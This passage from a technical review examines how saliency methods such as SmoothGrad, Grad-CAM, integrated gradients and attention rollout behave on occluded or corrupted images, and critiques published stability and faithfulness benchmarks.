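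### SmoothGrad on a flat area

In the three-pixel example, SmoothGrad gives the same result as the vanilla gradient, because each derivative is a linear function of the pixels and the noise averages out. In a network with ReLUs, SmoothGrad can give nonzero derivatives in a flat area where the vanilla gradient is zero. Suppose a unit compares two neighbouring hidden pixels, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 0.2)$. With a flat fill, the two pixels are equal, so the unit is off and its derivative is zero. If SmoothGrad adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to each pixel, $a - b$ exceeds 0.2 in about 17% of the noisy copies, so the averaged derivative with respect to $a$ is about 0.17.

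This signal comes from the model, but it shows how the model responds to noise at that position rather than to the flat black area in the image. The fill colour can also matter. If the code clips the noisy copies to the valid range, black pixels can only become lighter, by 0.06 on average at this noise level, while the average value of mid-grey pixels stays the same.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) suggests that SmoothGrad maps look smooth because the method changes each pixel independently, even though neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values. In a flat occluder all neighbouring pixels are identical, so the noise adds variation where the image had none. It is therefore worth computing the vanilla gradient there before interpreting any colour that SmoothGrad adds.

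### How Grad-CAM colours an occluder

Grad-CAM does not multiply by pixel values, so no fill colour automatically leaves the hidden area blank. Instead, heatmap colour from the visible surroundings usually spreads across the occluder's edge. Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the coarse map by bilinear interpolation, which mixes the values of the nearest cells according to distance. With a 14 by 14 grid on a 224-pixel image, each cell is 16 pixels wide. If a visible cell has the value 1 and a hidden neighbour has 0, the enlarged map falls steadily from one centre to the other, passing 0.5 at the boundary and reaching 0 eight pixels inside the occluder.

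The last convolutional layer of ResNet50 has only 7 by 7 cells, so the colour reaches 16 pixels. Imagine a 32-pixel square that covers exactly one of these cells, with a value of 0 in that cell and 1 in all eight neighbours. At a position $(u, v)$, measured from the centre of the square in cell widths, the enlarged map shows

$$1 - (1-|u|)(1-|v|)$$

The heat over the hidden square averages 44% of the map's maximum and reaches 75% at the corners. Selvaraju and colleagues draw boxes around objects by keeping everything above 15% of the maximum. About 95% of the hidden square would pass that threshold, even though its own cell contributes nothing.

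Viewing the raw grid removes this effect, but some colour under the occluder may remain. A cell in a late layer depends on an area larger than itself, so it can respond to the occluder's edge or to visible content beside it. Grad-CAM also gives a feature map the same weight at every position, so an active cell adds to the saliency map even if the derivative of the class score is zero at that position.

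### Other baselines

The most direct fix for integrated gradients is to replace the single-colour baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several alternatives, including a blurred copy of the image, random noise and photographs from the training set. A single random baseline can still match a pixel by chance and give it zero attribution, so the article averages the maps over many baselines, an approach known as expected gradients. Averaging over black and white baselines in the three-pixel example has a similar effect, giving both hidden pixels a value.

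The article compared the baselines on 1,000 photographs that the CNN Inception V4 classified correctly, removing the highest-ranked pixels and tracking the score. Using training photographs or uniform noise as the baseline worked better than most alternatives. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. In a different test, which removed a box around each map's centre of mass, all baselines performed similarly and only slightly better than random maps. The article does not identify a best baseline.

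These results need careful reading, because a test that removes pixels has a baseline of its own. For a linear score $w^\top x$, replacing pixel $i$ with a fill value $b_i$ lowers the score by

$$w_i(x_i - b_i)$$

This is the attribution that integrated gradients with baseline $b$ assigns to the pixel. A deletion test can therefore give a higher score to the map whose baseline matches the fill, even if another baseline suits the user's question better.

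A blurred baseline has an obvious weakness on occluded photographs, which the comparison did not start from. Blurring leaves the middle of a large black rectangle black. Near a long, straight edge between black and white, a blur with a standard deviation of 20 pixels gives the baseline a value of 50% of white at the edge, 16% at 20 pixels inside the rectangle and 2% at 40 pixels inside. The map can then show a coloured rim around an empty centre, whatever the network does with the centre. A region that is already heavily blurred also changes little when blurred again, so it tends to fade from the map.

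Baselines from the training set avoid this, but they compare the occluder with content from unrelated photographs. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that integrated gradients with a black baseline underestimates the importance of dark pixels, and that expected gradients overestimates the importance of the background. The paper instead draws baselines from the neighbourhood of the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that the path from a zero baseline starts outside the training data, where the data never constrained the gradients. If the photograph is occluded, the path may also end outside the training data, and a better baseline can't fix this because it only changes where the path starts.

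Other researchers change the path. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, 2020) uses progressively blurred versions of the image and needs no separate baseline, though the middle of a large flat occluder still hardly changes under mild blurring. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar, 2020) averages gradients over simplified versions of the image. These come from singular value decomposition, which writes an image as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by how much of the image each one accounts for. The paper supports its maps only with example pictures.

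Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, use the same decomposition, but they apply it to the difference between image and baseline and add the largest patterns first. They report cleaner maps and better scores than existing path-based methods achieve. Their path can put colour where ordinary integrated gradients must be blank. For a difference of

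$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

the hidden pixel at the lower right rises to about 0.4 along the path and then returns to zero. If its derivative changes in the meantime, the two movements do not cancel and the pixel receives a nonzero value. That value reflects the model's behaviour on intermediate images, which also depends on the chosen path.

### Smoothing hidden layers and filtering the gradient

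Herdt and colleagues compute maps in a CNN's hidden layers, which gives more detail than Grad-CAM and less noise than pixel-level maps. Replacing strided convolutions with the smoother layers they trained lowered ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.17 percentage points. With DeepLIFT, the deletion score worsened, but the insertion score rose by 2.14% on average. The insertion score is higher when adding a map's top-ranked pixels to a blurred copy of the image quickly raises the class score.

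A simpler variant needs no training. During the backward pass, it averages four copies of the gradient, shifted by one cell in different directions. This raised the insertion score by 0.84% but made the deletion score 16.2% worse. The averaging also moves some gradient into neighbouring cells, which could carry it across the edge of an occluder. The insertion and deletion tests cover parts of the image only after the map has been computed, so they do not measure how the method behaves on a photograph that was occluded from the start.

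Muzellec and colleagues leave the network alone and filter its gradient. Their method, FORGrad, splits the gradient into coarse and fine spatial patterns with a Fourier transform and discards those above a cut-off frequency. They choose the cut-off separately for each network and attribution method, by maximising faithfulness on one set of images, and then test it on 1,280 others. The results for ResNet50 were as follows:

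| Method | Faithfulness before and after | Instability before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.67 → 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.42 → 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.72 → 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.22 → 0.21 |

Faithfulness rose for all four methods, but integrated gradients became slightly less stable. A second measure of faithfulness, which removes random groups of pixels, hardly changed. The stability test added random noise to the images, and the paper's main experiments included no photographs that were already occluded.

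Low-pass filtering also makes the map harder to interpret near the edge of a hidden region. In one example, the best cut-off was 10 cycles per image. On a 224-pixel image, the shortest remaining wavelength is then about 22 pixels, which is wider than a 16-pixel patch. Gradient from the visible surroundings can therefore spread into a small hidden patch, much as it does in Grad-CAM.

With gradient times input, the same hidden region can come out blank or coloured, even with the same network and cut-off, depending on when the filter is applied. Filtering the gradient before multiplying it by the input leaves a region of zeros exactly blank, while filtering the finished map lets colour spread into it. Muzellec and colleagues got better scores by filtering the gradient than by filtering the finished map.

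### Corrected backward passes for transformers

Gradient times input has a further problem in transformers, which Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, trace to layers that multiply or divide their inputs. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the mean from a vector and divides the result by its standard deviation. Making the whole vector 1% larger leaves the output practically unchanged, so the products of each value and its derivative add up to zero:

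$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LN}(x)}{\partial x_i} \approx 0$$

A normalization layer passes on information, but its gradient-times-input products sum to zero. LibraGrad treats the layer's standard deviation as a constant in the backward pass, which makes the products sum to the layer's output. It also treats attention weights and the gates in some activation functions as constants. None of this alters the forward pass, so the predictions stay the same.

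Mehri and colleagues covered the highest-ranked parts of each image first and scored each method by how much accuracy the network lost. They report that correcting the backward pass improved the average score over seven transformers from 30.7 to 45.1 for gradient times input, and from 40.6 to 64.2 for FullGrad+, which adds up contributions from all layers and their bias terms. A random ranking scored 25.4. Agreement with object outlines also improved. The correction for layer normalisation mattered most. Without it, the score of FullGrad+ on one network fell from 71.7 to 49.9, close to the 48.0 of the uncorrected method.

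Mehri and colleagues' tables contain exceptions to the improvement they call universal. On medical X-rays, the score for gradient times input fell from 25.5 to 21.6. On the largest DeiT3 network, a Grad-CAM variant's agreement with object outlines fell from 60.3 to 46.7.

One of the data sets, ImageNet-Hard, includes images from ImageNet-C, so the evaluation covered some natural corruption. FullGrad+ improved from 80.1 to 87.6 on this set, but there is no separate result for the corrupted images. The main experiments do not start from occluded images.

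With LibraGrad, gradient times input still gives a zero-filled patch a score of zero, because it still multiplies the gradient by the pixel value. FullGrad+ can give such a patch a nonzero score, since the patch's vector in later layers is generally not zero. LibraGrad's corrected backward pass also leaves out some real effects. If it treats the factor $(1 - x_3)$ in the three-pixel example as a gate on pixel 1 and holds it constant, the gradient changes from $(1, 2, -1)$ to $(1, 2, 0)$. Hidden pixel 3 then appears irrelevant, although lightening it would lower the score.

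A LibraGrad map also omits a patch's influence on the attention weights, though it includes the content that the patch contributes through them. A user who wants to know whether an occluder redirects attention therefore needs another test. Gu and colleagues traced DeiT's weakness against adversarial patches to this influence on the weights.

Integrated gradients does not easily avoid these problems. With 50 steps, the sum of its values was off from the actual difference in score by an average of 6.2 across the seven transformers. We should check that the values add up to this difference before interpreting a blank region in the map.

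### When hiding pixels improves the prediction

A hidden region can also help the network. In the three-pixel example, the white baseline gives pixel 3 a value of +1 because the score is one point higher when that pixel is black. *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods* (Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect in trained networks. The study ranked pixels by the derivative of the training loss, which measures the error relative to the true label. The ranking ran from the most negative derivative to the most positive, since brightening a pixel with a negative derivative reduces the loss.

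A ten-class network classified MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, with 99.03% accuracy. After Subramanian and colleagues replaced the lowest-ranked 10% of pixels with the data set's average value, accuracy rose to 99.6%. When they ranked pixels by gradient times input and replaced 70% of them, accuracy was still 99.3%, compared with 42.7% when they chose the pixels at random. A network that detects singing in audio recordings also performed better at some occlusion levels.

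A first-order estimate offers an explanation. If $g_i$ is the derivative of the loss $L$, replacing pixel $x_i$ with the value $b$ changes the loss by about

$$\Delta L \approx g_i\,(b - x_i)$$

Filling a bright pixel that has a positive derivative with a darker value makes the resulting change negative, so the prediction improves. A white fill has the opposite effect on dark pixels with a positive derivative. Subramanian and colleagues observed this reversal when they filled with the brightest value. Low-ranked pixels in a signed map may therefore still be important, and some count against the correct answer. The effect mostly disappeared when they ranked pixels by absolute value, which combines evidence for and against a class.

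The ranking requires the true label, so it can't be used to improve predictions on new images. The label can also leak through the choice of pixels. On a version of the task with only zeros and ones, the network was still 99.5% accurate after the researchers replaced all but two of the 784 pixels with the average value. The remaining pixels were in the centre for a one and off-centre for a zero, so their position alone could reveal the answer. When the researchers used the darkest value instead of the average, accuracy fell to 78.7%.

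## Measured stability of saliency maps under noise, blur and compression

We can work out which artefacts a saliency map can contain from the formula behind the method, but we have to measure how much maps change on real damaged images. Several studies have done this by corrupting images, computing the maps before and after, and comparing the two. Their results are hard to interpret because sometimes a map should change.

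### Ten methods on corrupted medical images

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues at the University of Genoa tested ten explanation methods on three sets of medical images: skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They used four CNNs (ResNet50, DenseNet121, VGG16 and ConvNeXt) and four transformers (ViT, DeiT, PiT and MedViT). The corruptions were reduced contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise, which they applied to the whole of every test image. They used the default settings of an existing corruption toolkit and do not state the severity level.

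The CNNs were tested with eight methods: the vanilla gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM and two of its variants. One variant, Grad-CAM++, also uses second-order gradients, and the other, FinerCAM, compares the target class with similar classes. The transformers were tested only with AttnLRP, which passes relevance back through the attention layers by special rules, and Grad-CAM++ with LibraGrad's corrected backward pass. Because the methods differed, the results can't show whether CNNs or transformers have steadier maps.

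Repetto and colleagues kept only the positive values in each map and compared maps by SSIM, by the $\ell_2$ distance and by a new measure, $\rho$. For $\rho$, they average each map over 3 by 3 pixels and rescale it so that its values add up to one. They then compute

$$\rho = 1 - \mathrm{JSD}(D_a \,\|\, D_b), \qquad \mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(D_a\|M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(D_b\|M)$$

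where $D_a$ and $D_b$ are the rescaled maps, $M$ is their average and KL is the divergence that measured missingness bias earlier, here with logarithms to base 2. A value of 1 means that the maps are identical. These are the results for ResNet50 on the skin lesions, which it classified with 91% accuracy before corruption. Each cell gives $\rho$ first and SSIM second.

| Corruption | Accuracy | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad |
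|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced contrast | 90% | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.77 / 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 77% | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.77 / 0.61 |
| Speckle noise | 73% | 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.75 / 0.61 |

On this network, Grad-CAM++ has the steadiest maps of the three by both measures, except under JPEG compression, where SmoothGrad has the lower $\ell_2$ distance (9.6 against 25.9). But that distance depends on how many bright pixels a map has, so a broad heatmap can score worse than a sparse one even when its shape changes less. Stability also depends on the network. Reduced contrast left ConvNeXt's accuracy at 93%, but its Grad-CAM maps had an SSIM of only 0.60, compared with 0.92 for ResNet50.

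The SmoothGrad column hardly changes from row to row, although accuracy falls by 17 percentage points. Repetto and colleagues also ran an attack that alters the explanation but preserves the prediction, and SmoothGrad's scores on ResNet50 were again almost the same (0.78 and 0.62). This may be because SmoothGrad adds new random noise on every run, so even two maps of the same clean image would reach an SSIM of only about 0.6. In that case the column would mostly reflect this added noise. Computing the clean map twice and comparing the results would show whether this is true.

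The new measure also needs a reference value, because its value for unrelated maps is not zero. If two maps each spread their score evenly over half of the image, in large blocks, and the halves overlap only by chance, $\rho$ is 0.5. Chance agreement is higher for fine speckle, because averaging over 3 by 3 pixels evens the speckle out. If every pixel is drawn independently from a normal distribution centered on zero, with negative values set to zero, the formula gives about 0.9 for two unrelated maps.

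The gap between $\rho$ and SSIM matters most for the vanilla gradient. With reduced contrast, its maps on ResNet50 had a $\rho$ of 0.82 but an SSIM of only 0.36. Repetto and colleagues interpret a similar gap in their attack experiments as a sign that the map's overall structure often survives, but chance agreement between two speckled maps could also produce it.

On transformers, which method is more stable depends on the measure. After JPEG compression of the skin images, AttnLRP on ViT had a higher SSIM than the LibraGrad version (0.76 against 0.42) but a lower $\rho$ (0.59 against 0.79).

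### Small perturbations and steadier networks

Other recent studies used weaker noise and restricted themselves to images that the networks classify correctly. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compared 11 methods on ResNet-50, ViT-Base and CLIP, a model that learned from pairs of images and captions. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten medical data sets. Their measure, sensitivity, is the largest change in the map that they find for any perturbation $e$ up to a size $r$:

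$$\mathrm{SENS}(x) = \max_{\|e\|_2 \le r} \|g(x+e) - g(x)\|$$

Here $g$ is the saliency method, and lower values mean steadier maps. The ranking of methods depends strongly on the network, as these results for ImageNet illustrate:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.196 | 0.152 | 0.204 |
| IG-IDGI, a denoised form of integrated gradients | 0.120 | 0.641 | 0.153 |
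| Occlusion with a sliding square | 0 | 0.467 | 0.494 |

Kowsar and colleagues attribute the zero in the last row to the fixed positions of the sliding square. This can't be the full explanation, because the input image still changes, and the same square gave 0.467 on ViT-Base. Until someone explains the zero, it is weak evidence that occlusion maps on ResNet-50 are perfectly stable.

They also measured infidelity, which compares the change in score that a map predicts for a small perturbation with the actual change. Infidelity differed little between methods, while sensitivity varied by nearly a factor of ten. Methods with low infidelity often had fairly high sensitivity, so a stability ranking can't replace a test of faithfulness. Similarly, attention rollout produced consistently stable maps in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark but located the object poorly.

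Changing the network can also make saliency maps more stable, depending on how stability is measured. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* compares ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones on 1,000 test images per data set that all the networks classify correctly. When the researchers added Gaussian noise that left the prediction unchanged, the maps before and after the noise were more similar by SSIM for the adversarially trained networks. But these networks did worse on relative output stability, which relates the change in the map to the change in the logits and is better when lower. For the vanilla gradient, adversarial training raised it from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

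This measure can rise because the map changes more, or because the logits change less while the map changes as before. Since adversarial training is meant to make outputs less sensitive, the second is plausible here. The paper's remedy, blurring the feature maps in an early layer during adversarial training, lowered the ImageNette value to 2.77. However, accuracy on clean ImageNette images fell from 96.3% for the ordinary network to 70.8% after adversarial training and 66.6% with the added blur.

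### When a map ought to change

A saliency map should change when, and only when, the network's reasoning changes. An explanation method that returned the same image for every input would be perfectly stable but useless. Researchers can't observe the network's reasoning directly, so they need a substitute for it.

Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, use the predicted label. They define consistency as the average SSIM between the maps before and after a transformation that leaves the label unchanged. Sensitivity, in a different sense from Kowsar and colleagues, is the average of 1 − SSIM over cases where the label changes. These include cases where the image stays the same but an earlier, partly trained version of the network gives it another label. The score COSE is the harmonic mean of the two:

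$$\mathrm{COSE} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{consistency} \cdot \text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

The harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low. Three invented methods illustrate its effect:

| Method | SSIM, label unchanged | SSIM, label changed | Consistency | Sensitivity | COSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly frozen map | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 18% |
| Map that ignores the label | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
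| Responsive map | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 75% |

An ordinary average would give the nearly frozen map 53% and rank it above the second method. The harmonic mean avoids this, but it has a weakness, which can be seen in the second row. If the similarity has the same average value $s$ whether or not the label changes, COSE equals $2s(1-s)$, which can be as high as 50%. It is therefore more informative to compare published scores with 50% than with zero.

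Daroya and colleagues evaluated seven methods on ResNet50, ConvNeXt, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. They used five data sets and varied the pre-training. The transformations included blur, changes of contrast and brightness, rotation and flipping, and for the geometric ones they reversed the movement on the map before comparing. The overall scores were as follows:

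| Method | COSE |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 64.66% |
| Blurred integrated gradients | 63.23% |
| Integrated gradients | 61.33% |
| LIME | 60.11% |
| SmoothGrad | 57.94% |
| Guided integrated gradients | 54.73% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 54.59% |

These scores are harmonic means, which never exceed ordinary means, so Grad-CAM's consistency and sensitivity must add up to at least 1.29. Its maps were therefore at least 0.29 more similar, by SSIM, when the label stayed the same than when it changed. For Grad-CAM++, the same calculation gives a minimum gap of only 0.09. Part of each gap may come from the partly trained networks rather than the transformed images.

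Grad-CAM++ had the most stable maps in the Genoa table, and in Daroya and colleagues' study it was second to Grad-CAM in consistency. Yet it had the lowest COSE, which means its maps change too little when the label changes. The two studies used different images and corruptions, but together their results are a good reason not to choose a method by stability alone.

The label is only a rough substitute for reasoning, and it can mislead in both directions. In one of Daroya and colleagues' examples, a transformation changes the prediction from "flamingo" to "ibis". A network that confuses two birds may well have relied on the same body both times, so a similar map could be correct. This could also help explain Grad-CAM's low score of 44.01% with ResNet50 on a set of 200 bird species. Daroya and colleagues attribute the score to the large areas that Grad-CAM highlights, but some of the similarity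 between maps may be justified.

Conversely, a network can keep the same label while relying on different parts of the image. If fog hides a dog's head, the network may still recognise the dog by its legs, and a faithful map should then shift towards them. COSE would count that shift as inconsistency. This error is likely to grow with the amount of damage, so consistency is easiest to interpret for mild corruption. Daroya and colleagues stayed closer to that case by training their networks with the same kinds of transformation.

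COSE also may not show the effect of severity. As the photometric transformations (those that alter colours or sharpness) became stronger, consistency fell and sensitivity rose, so COSE, which combines the two, stayed roughly constant. The same pattern would appear if the maps became less similar whether or not the label changed.

It is therefore better to report the similarity separately for images whose prediction stayed the same and images whose prediction changed, along with the number of images in each group. In the Genoa results, speckle noise lowered ResNet50's accuracy from 91% to 73%, so at least 18% of the images were no longer classified correctly. Grad-CAM's average SSIM of 0.68 could mean 0.68 in both groups. It could also mean 0.75 for the 82% whose prediction stayed the same and 0.36 for the other 18%, which would be a much better result for Grad-CAM.

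Separate averages for images whose label changes and images whose label stays the same can still mislead. At the same nominal severity, the corruption probably alters the first group more, and that alone can make their maps less similar. A fair comparison would match the two groups by corruption type, severity and the change in the pixels.

### Training a network to restore its clean map

*Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2022) treats the Grad-CAM map of the clean image as correct and measures how far the map of the damaged image departs from it, using the correlation between the two maps' pixel values. The paper calls this "CAM faithfulness", but in this report's terms it is closer to stability, because it does not measure whether the network uses the highlighted pixels.

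The main experiment applied Gaussian blur to whole ImageNette photographs, scaled to at most 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. Stronger blur lowered both the accuracy and the similarity of the saliency maps to those for the unblurred photographs. In one photograph of a man holding a fish, the map for "fish" moved from the fish to the man. With the strongest blur, a standard deviation of 32 pixels, the ordinary network predicted "dog".

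Ordinary fine-tuning on damaged images didn't reliably repair the maps. In an experiment with shifted colours, the fine-tuned network was about as accurate as the original, but its maps were less similar to the clean ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore added the map itself to the training objective:

$$L = L_y(y, \hat{y}) + \omega_M L_M(\tilde{M}, \hat{M}) + \omega_b L_b(b, \hat{b})$$

The first term penalises wrong labels. The second penalises differences between the clean map $\tilde{M}$ and the new network's map $\hat{M}$ of the damaged image. The third trains the network to estimate the strength $b$ of the damage, and the weights $\omega$ set the balance between the terms. On blurred photographs from wearable cameras, training this way raised the similarity to the clean maps by up to 229%, compared with less than 44% for fine-tuning. It also improved accuracy on damaged images.

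The retrained network's maps also agreed better with people's judgement. In a study, 32 participants each marked the important parts of an unblurred photograph on a 5 by 5 grid. The ordinary network's maps of blurred photographs matched these marks only 21 to 44% as well as the clean map did, while the retrained network's maps reached 69 to 79%. But the participants marked what they themselves considered important for the label, so the study measures only how plausible the maps are to people.

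Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the deviating map shows which parts of the damaged image are important to the ordinary network's prediction. If that network did use the man to predict "fish", its map was right and the clean-looking map would hide the problem. The retrained network may have learned to use the fish. Its better accuracy suggests this, but the similarity score can't confirm it because the training optimised that score. A more direct test would be to restore or cover the fish in the blurred photograph and check the retrained network's prediction.

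Later work uses the same kind of training signal mainly to improve recognition. *AR2* (2025) aligns the class activation maps of clean and corrupted images to make CNNs more robust. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains vision transformers to give consistent attributions under geometric transformations and also reports fewer errors on corrupted images. These gains suggest that the training changed the features the networks use, but they do not show whether a corrupted image's map can be trusted when the network has not had this training.

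### Why deletion and insertion are doubtful judges

Many studies also check faithfulness with a deletion test. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) contains an early form of this test. Current versions usually set the pixels to zero and compute the area under the class-probability curve. A smaller area is better in the deletion test, while a larger area is better in the insertion test.

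The deletion test masks large regions of the image, so missingness bias can distort its scores. On a damaged photograph, the test adds this masking to the existing damage.

Scores can also be misleading when the damage resembles the fill. If a black square covers a cyclist and the test deletes pixels by painting them black, deleting the square changes nothing, so a map that correctly ranks the square first would get a poor score. An insertion test that starts from a blurred copy has a similar problem with blurred photographs, because the starting image already resembles the finished one.

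A further problem is that deletion and insertion scores vary with the network's confidence. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, evaluated nine saliency methods on 12 CNNs with 2,000 images. Adversarially trained networks, whose confidence was about 1.8 times lower, always did better than ordinary networks in the deletion test and worse in the insertion test. Across ten of the networks, the rank correlation between average confidence and average deletion score was 0.88; for single images, it was 0.78. In one photograph of a pay phone, the maps of an ordinary and an adversarially trained GoogLeNet looked alike, but each test gave a different map the better score.

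Corruption also lowers confidence, so it can distort a comparison within a single network. Suppose the probability of the target class starts at 0.90 on the clean image and the area under the deletion curve is 0.36. On the damaged image, the probability starts at 0.45 and falls in the same proportions, which gives an area of 0.18. The map of the damaged image then looks twice as faithful, although deletion had the same relative effect. Dividing each curve by its starting value corrects this example, but it is unreliable when the starting probability is close to zero.

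Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either test to compare networks whose confidence differs. The same caution applies to comparing clean and heavily corrupted images. The tests are more defensible for ranking several maps of the same image on the same network, provided the ranking holds for more than one fill.

### Retraining and imputation

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", trains networks on masked images so that such images are not unfamiliar at test time. For each saliency method, it removes a given share of the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the result and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels carried information that the new network could not get from the remaining pixels.

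ROAR requires a lot of computation. Nourelahi and colleagues left it out because testing five removal levels with their networks and methods would have taken more than 500 training runs, even without repetitions. The retrained network may also work differently from the original. If the original recognises a dog by its head and ROAR removes the head, the retrained network can learn to use the tail. Its accuracy then stays high, and the original network's map gets a poor score even though it is correct.

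A retrained network could also learn to predict the label from the shape of the removed region, as Subramanian and colleagues' digits illustrated. With corrupted images, retraining also teaches the new network to handle the corruption, so ROAR would partly remove the behaviour we wanted to explain.

ROAD, short for "remove and debias", replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves a system of linear equations for all the missing pixels together. This makes the outline of the mask harder to detect. ROAD keeps the original network without retraining it, so it needs far less compute than ROAR. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* uses ROAD to check faithfulness.

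This kind of imputation works best for small gaps. It fills a large gap with a smooth blend of colours that rarely looks like part of a photograph. If the image is corrupted, the neighbouring pixels used to fill the gap are also damaged. In a very noisy photograph, the smooth filling would stand out from its surroundings, and the network could still react to its outline. Nobody appears to have checked how well ROAD works on images that were already heavily corrupted.

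### Severity without area

The studies that measured how maps change under noise, blur or compression all altered the whole image:

| Study | Strength of the damage | Treatment of changed predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Repetto and colleagues | One default setting per corruption | Mixed with unchanged ones |
| Kowsar and colleagues | Small perturbations | Only images classified correctly before the perturbation |
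| *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* | Gaussian noise that preserves the prediction | Excluded |
| Daroya and colleagues | Many strengths | Separate, then combined in COSE |
| Zhang and colleagues | Several levels of blur, colour shift and darkness | Mixed with unchanged ones |

Gu and colleagues varied the corrupted fraction at a fixed severity, but measured the networks' errors rather than the similarity of gradient maps. Jain and colleagues varied the share of masked patches and measured predictions. No published study appears to vary the corrupted fraction at a fixed severity and measure how gradient saliency maps change.

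Even if we measured map similarity at every severity of whole-image corruption, we would not know what fraction of an image can be corrupted before its gradient map stops being useful. For example, blurring a whole photograph removes fine detail everywhere and adds no edges, whereas blurring half of it leaves the other half intact and can create a visible border. The network may then rely on the intact half, which is impossible when the whole photograph is blurred.

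## Attention rollout and averaged feature maps as substitutes

Gu and colleagues used attention rollout and averaged feature maps to argue that DeiT relies on the intact patches of a damaged image, while ResNet treats all patches alike. Both maps come from a single forward pass, so gradient noise can't affect them. But each omits a different, large part of what determines the class score.

### How attention rollout works

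Each row of a transformer's attention matrix lists the weights with which one token takes in information from all the tokens, and the row adds up to one. After the first layer, every token already holds a mixture of several patches, so the attention matrix of a late layer is a poor guide to the image itself. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed rollout to trace the mixture back to the input:

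1. Average the attention matrices of all heads in a layer. Heads are parallel self-attention units, each with its own weights.
2. Add the identity matrix, because a skip connection adds each token's old vector to the new information.
3. Halve the result, so that each row adds up to one again.
4. Multiply the matrices of all the layers, with the later ones on the left.
5. Take the class token's row, leave out its entry for itself, and arrange the other values on the patch grid.

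With $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$ for the averaged attention in layer $\ell$, this is

$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

Take a class token and two patches, A and B, with the same attention in two layers. The rows below are in the order class, A, B:

$$\bar{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

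The class row of the product $\hat{A}\hat{A}$ is

$$0.5\,(0.5, 0.4, 0.1) + 0.4\,(0, 1, 0) + 0.1\,(0, 0.25, 0.75) = (0.25, 0.625, 0.125)$$

Patch A scores five times as high as patch B, although the class token's own attention to A is only four times its attention to B. The score ratio is higher because B takes in some of A's content in the first layer and passes it on in the second.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text. They trained a small transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then blanked out one word at a time and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, where they used input gradients as the reference, the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. They advise caution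 because the method makes many simplifying assumptions. For example, rollout weights the skip connection and the attention equally in every layer, and it omits the small networks between the attention layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses the word "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for exactly how the token vectors develop.

### How to average feature maps

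A ResNet has no attention matrices. Gu and colleagues instead averaged its $K$ feature maps at each position and laid the result over the photograph:

$$F_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A^k_{ij}$$

If three filters respond with 6, 0 and 0 at one position and with 2, 2 and 2 at another, both positions get the value 2 in an averaged feature map. The map shows how strongly the filters respond on average, but not which of them respond.

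The classifier needs to know which filters respond. At the end of a ResNet, it averages each feature map over all $Z$ positions and forms a weighted sum with a separate set of weights $w_{ck}$ for every class:

$$S_c = b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_{ck}A^k_{ij}$$

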